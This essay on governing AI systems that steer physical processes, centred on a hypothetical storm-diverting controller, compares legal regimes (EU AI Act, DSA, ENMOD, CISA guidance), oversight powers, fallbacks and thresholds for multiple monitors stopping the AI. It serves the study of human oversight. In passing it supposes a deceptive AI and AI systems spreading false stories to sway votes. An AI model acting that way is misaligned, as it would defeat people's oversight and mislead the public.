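When an operator overrides the AI, they cancel or replace one push, and the AI then corrects the storm's course from there, whereas switching the AI off ends all corrections. If the plan needs five days of pushes and the operator switches the AI off after three, the storm is left off its natural course and might hit a town it would otherwise have missed. A careful design would allow a push only if the storm would stay on an acceptable course without any further pushes.

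One reasonable way to divide the powers is as follows:

| Power | Holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Elected representatives of both coasts, before the storm season | Nobody knows yet which coast will be in danger |
| Choosing what to measure | The regulator, after consulting the public | The agency and the developer would be tempted to choose measures that flatter them |
| Setting limits | The regulator, using software separate from the AI | The AI can't loosen limits it can't reach |
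| Seeing the records | The regulator and both coasts at once, everyone else after the storm | Each coast has a reason to look for pushes that harm it |
| Overriding a push | The agency's operator, plus an official from any coast the push would endanger | The operator alone answers to the agency |
| Switching off | The operator or the regulator | One may be unreachable or unwilling |

The AI may propose and carry out pushes within the limits, and it may stop if its measurements fail. The developer holds none of the six powers in this table, but it could gain all of them if it can update the software at any time, because updates can change the target, the measures and the limits. The regulator would therefore need to approve updates too.

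### What the EU AI Act covers

Existing law assigns only some of these powers. The main rules had this status in November 2026:

| Rules | Status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act: ban on manipulative techniques | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, including critical infrastructure | Apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| EU AI Act: the same duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts | Apply from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
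| EU Digital Services Act: systemic-risk duties for very large platforms | In force, for the first platforms since August 2023 |
| ENMOD convention on hostile environmental modification | In force since October 1978 |
| Guidance from nine government agencies on AI in industrial control | Published in December 2025, voluntary |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, partly because companies lacked technical standards they could use to show compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had by then published only one of the standards, on quality management.

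The critical-infrastructure category covers AI used as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission published draft guidelines on it in May 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the category as narrow. The AI must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and the authorities must have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. AI that only improves efficiency or reduces costs is not covered.

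The European Commission classes AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that only analyses traffic flow. It also excludes from the high-risk class an AI system that forecasts power grid imbalances, perhaps every 15 minutes, under human supervision. The Commission accepts that these forecasts directly influence market players, and that a faulty one could mislead them, which could affect the grid's stability. It excludes the system because it finds no direct link between the system and the potential harm. A test that requires a direct link will miss much indirect control, which works by influencing what others do.

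The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The category could also grow. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission noted proposals in May 2026 to add systems integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure, but considered it too early to amend the list. It has to review the list every year.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them safely. Addleshaw Goddard points out that adding a human supervisor doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The article gives only the operator's staff the power to override the system, not the other people it affects, and lets the operator and the developer set the target.

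Older systems may be exempt from these duties for years. McCann FitzGerald explains that the duties won't apply to systems already in use before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which lawyers wrote and Microsoft promoted, adds that if a company sells even one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties. Because infrastructure can run for decades, the exemption gives companies a reason to leave old designs unchanged.

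The storm controller would probably not count as high-risk, since the Act's list doesn't include weather modification. The Act also exempts AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

A separate EU code of practice covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The people responsible must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power. This divides power, but only within the developer, so nobody on the southern coast would hold any of these responsibilities.

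### Platforms, weather and industrial plants

The AI Act's ban on manipulation carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The ban covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, seriously distorts people's behaviour, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It would apply to a chatbot that tricks people out of their savings. The recommender in the earlier example, which led a gardener to read political posts, would probably be allowed because every post could have been honest and she chose to click on each one.

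The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year whether their service creates systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and to reduce those they find. They must also pay for independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, and offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. These duties concern the combined effect of a service, so a platform can't meet them by defending each post separately.

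However, each platform assesses itself first, looks only at its own service, and chooses its own remedies. The alternative feed may also come too late, because people can keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, as they did in the experiment on X.

The most relevant treaty for storms is the ENMOD convention, which just under 80 states have joined. Members promise not to make military or other hostile use of environmental modification that has widespread, long-lasting or severe effects on another member. An agreed note to the treaty lists cyclones among the things a state might manipulate.

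The word "hostile" leaves a large gap in the treaty. A government that pushed a storm south to save its own northern city could say it meant no harm, and the treaty explicitly permits peaceful uses. The treaty doesn't apply if the northern and southern coasts belong to the same country. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto action there. A violation would also be hard to prove, because a push made a week early could be small and the storm might have turned anyway.

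Guidance on industrial plants is more practical. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries in all, covers computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and dams. It recommends that operators:

- limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop,
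- decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control,
- log the AI's actions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell them apart from a person's,
- send data out to the AI instead of giving it permanent access to the plant's network,
- agree with suppliers on when AI features can be disabled, and keep control of the switch.

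Unlike Article 14, the guidance directly addresses the supplier's power over the operator. But it is voluntary, and it covers the plant's safety rather than who decides its purpose. Its strongest cautions are about AI that acts directly on equipment. CISA expects companies to use language models mainly in their business networks, to plan work and improve procedures. A planning system there could still steer the plant by choosing its schedule, much as the greenhouse's outer controller did by changing a thermostat setting.

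### When every step is lawful

Most of these rules apply to one system, company or action at a time. Suppose a regulator approves any change to how AI systems manage a river if it raises a town's flood risk by no more than 1%. Five companies each make ten changes of that size. The town's risk rises by 64%, although every change was lawful and nobody planned the result. If each company sees only its own records, none of them can calculate the total.

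Competition law has begun to deal with a similar problem. Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abusive Exclusionary Conduct* reports that the European Commission now sees the concept of "tacit coordination", in which firms act in step without any agreement, as a possible way to tackle collusion between algorithms. For example, four fuel chains might each have a quarter of the market, below the 40% share at which a single firm usually starts to count as dominant. If their pricing programs learn not to undercut one another, the Commission could treat the four as dominant together. It would still have to show that they had abused that dominance, because dominance alone isn't illegal. The Commission has rarely used this approach, and it applies only to markets, not to floods or elections.

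A more general remedy is to limit the total harm. The regulator could cap the increase in the town's flood risk at 5%, whoever causes it, which would leave room for only four of the 50 changes. But it would need everyone's records and an estimate of what the risk would have been without the changes. It would also have to decide which companies got to use the allowance, which would make the regulator itself a powerful controller. And the method works only for harms that people can measure and add up, such as flood risk. Setting a limit on influence over public opinion would be much harder.

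### Algorithms that people adopt

Another approach is to stop AI from acting as the controller. Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, proposes "mediated control", in which an advanced AI produces "solutions, not actions":

1. People describe a problem, and the AI writes algorithms to deal with it. These can be ordinary computer programs or procedures for people to follow.
2. Engineers test every part separately and together. Where they can, they prove mathematically that the most critical parts meet their specification.
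3. Elected bodies, or voters in a referendum, decide whether to adopt an algorithm and which one.
4. Conventional computers run it, while people monitor it for unexpected behaviour.

Rivelli's main argument is that language models are probabilistic. They can answer the same question differently each time and sometimes make things up, while a fixed algorithm follows the same rules every time. Hospitals and airlines already use checklists because people are unreliable too, so it would be strange to hand critical systems to another unreliable decision-maker.

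Mediated control would suit the storm case fairly well, because the two coasts could debate a steering rule in spring and run it in autumn. The resource-sharing game described earlier is a small precedent, since players preferred the readable rule that the researchers had based on their AI manager.

But fixed rules don't guarantee predictable results. The logistic map follows one short rule and is still chaotic. Rivelli recognises that people can predict some deterministic programs only by running them, and recommends choosing other programs where possible and monitoring the rest. A developer could remove the randomness from a language model's answers without making them easier to understand. The main benefit of mediated control is that people can inspect and test an algorithm before it acts, although tests can miss errors, as Bun's did.

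Rivelli concedes that an algorithm for managing a process as complicated as an economy might be too slow to run or too intricate for anyone to follow, and that people might then go back to neural networks, which the fusion controller PACMAN already relies on. He would therefore reserve mediated control for safety-critical systems and accept mixed designs elsewhere. He also wants to keep some areas of life, such as art and personal relationships, largely free of algorithmic control.

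He doesn't claim that the scheme would stop a sufficiently advanced and deceptive AI. He would train the AI mainly on technical subjects and give it no goals of its own, but other AI systems could still spread false stories to sway the vote on an algorithm. A less dramatic problem is that if an AI writes all three options on a ballot, voters can't choose anything else.

Rivelli ends by asking "who controls the prompts?" and replies that deciding who holds power is an old problem, which AI designers wouldn't obviously make worse. That answer seems too quick, because the people who write the prompts choose the target and the measures, and in the storm case the choice of measure alone determined which coast was hit. Giving voters the final decision is of limited use if someone else has already made those choices.

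### Systems that depend on participation

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, objects to separating AI from people. In a talk covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he argued that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligent, since they can do things no individual can. In his view, digital systems cut off from people are less useful, and dangerous because they lack the feedback they need to stay stable.

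The point about feedback is more convincing as a claim about targets. It is wrong if taken literally, because a thermostat keeps a room stable with nobody in it. But a thermostat can't detect that the people in the room would rather save money, and a storm controller can't detect from its pressure readings that people on the southern coast object.

In Weyl's examples, people get the information they need to take part. Under Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing, factory workers learned enough about the whole production process to improve their own step. Polis, an online tool used in Taiwan, shows people the clusters of opinion and where apparently opposed groups agree. Before the storm season, people on the two coasts could use something similar to look for limits that both groups would accept.

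Participation is too slow for a control loop that runs 50 times a second, so it is better suited to choosing targets and limits than to making corrections. Somebody also has to decide what participants see. Weyl acknowledges that nobody can teach every line worker everything about making a car, so a company has to bet on which information matters most. Whoever chooses that information has some control over what the workers will suggest.

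### Rivals, limits and a fallback

Society could instead rely on several competing controllers to check one another. If the northern and southern coasts each had a storm controller, neither controller could quietly send a storm to the other coast. But the two might keep cancelling each other's pushes, and the storm would end up wherever the last push that wasn't cancelled sent it.

Rival controllers can also make it hard to say who is responsible for harm. Suppose a village lies 60 km south of where a storm would have landed. One controller pushes the storm 30 km south to protect a city, another pushes it 30 km south to protect a port, and the storm hits the village. Neither push alone would have caused this. A rule that makes both controllers pay for the damage would at least give them a reason to share their plans beforehand.

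Another design accepts a single controller but adds hard limits and a fallback that people have tested. A plant that tests its fallback by running without the AI one day in 30 loses about 3% of the AI's savings and must also pay to keep enough trained staff. The limits cost more because they block some useful actions as well as harmful ones.

If a government switched off an AI that was diverting a storm, people couldn't steer the storm by hand, so they would have to evacuate. But after several years of successful diversions, shelters and evacuation drills would look like a waste of money, even as more people moved to the coast because they thought it was safe. The government would have to keep paying for the shelters and drills if it wanted switching off the AI to remain a realistic option.

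### One controller or many

The case for central control is strongest where actions affect one another. A storm can take only one path, and a single controller can compare the risks to every coast, enforce a limit on total risk and be held accountable for the result. In RAND's simulated grid, letting too many operators make large moves sometimes ruined the outcome for all of them. But anyone who captures a central controller, including coup plotters, can change every outcome by changing one target. A flaw in the controller would also affect everyone at once.

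Dispersed control limits the damage that one mistake or one ruler can do, and it lets people use local knowledge. But it also means that controllers can interfere with each other, and it makes it less clear who is responsible for the outcome. How serious these problems are depends on the process. Two towns can run their own bus services with little trouble, but they can't steer the same hurricane independently.

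The dispute is easier to handle if some powers can be held by more organisations than others. One agency could make all the pushes while many organisations see its records. The power to stop it could also be shared. Suppose five bodies monitor the storm controller. Each detects 90% of real faults and raises a false alarm during 1% of storms, independently of the others.

| Bodies that must agree to stop the AI | Storms with a false stop | Real faults missed |
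|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| Two | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| All five | Almost none | 41% |

Requiring two of the five to agree avoids most false stops and still catches nearly every fault. The figures would be much worse if all five used the same AI model or the same satellite data, because the five would then tend to be wrong at the same time. The best threshold depends on what happens after a stop. A false stop may do little harm early in a storm's life, but it could cause a blackout on a power grid without a working fallback.

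Sharing the choice of target is harder. If both coasts have to agree before anyone steers a storm, a disagreement leaves the storm on its natural path. That suits the southern coast whenever storms naturally head north, so it could demand a lot in return for its consent. If the agency can act without consent, the northern coast has the advantage instead. No rule is neutral, and the most the coasts can do is choose one before they know where the next storm is going.

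A legislature can impose such a rule within one country, and a court can enforce it. Applying it between countries would require a treaty much more specific than ENMOD. That treaty would probably be easier to negotiate before anyone has a working storm controller, because a country that already owned one would have less to gain by sharing the decision.
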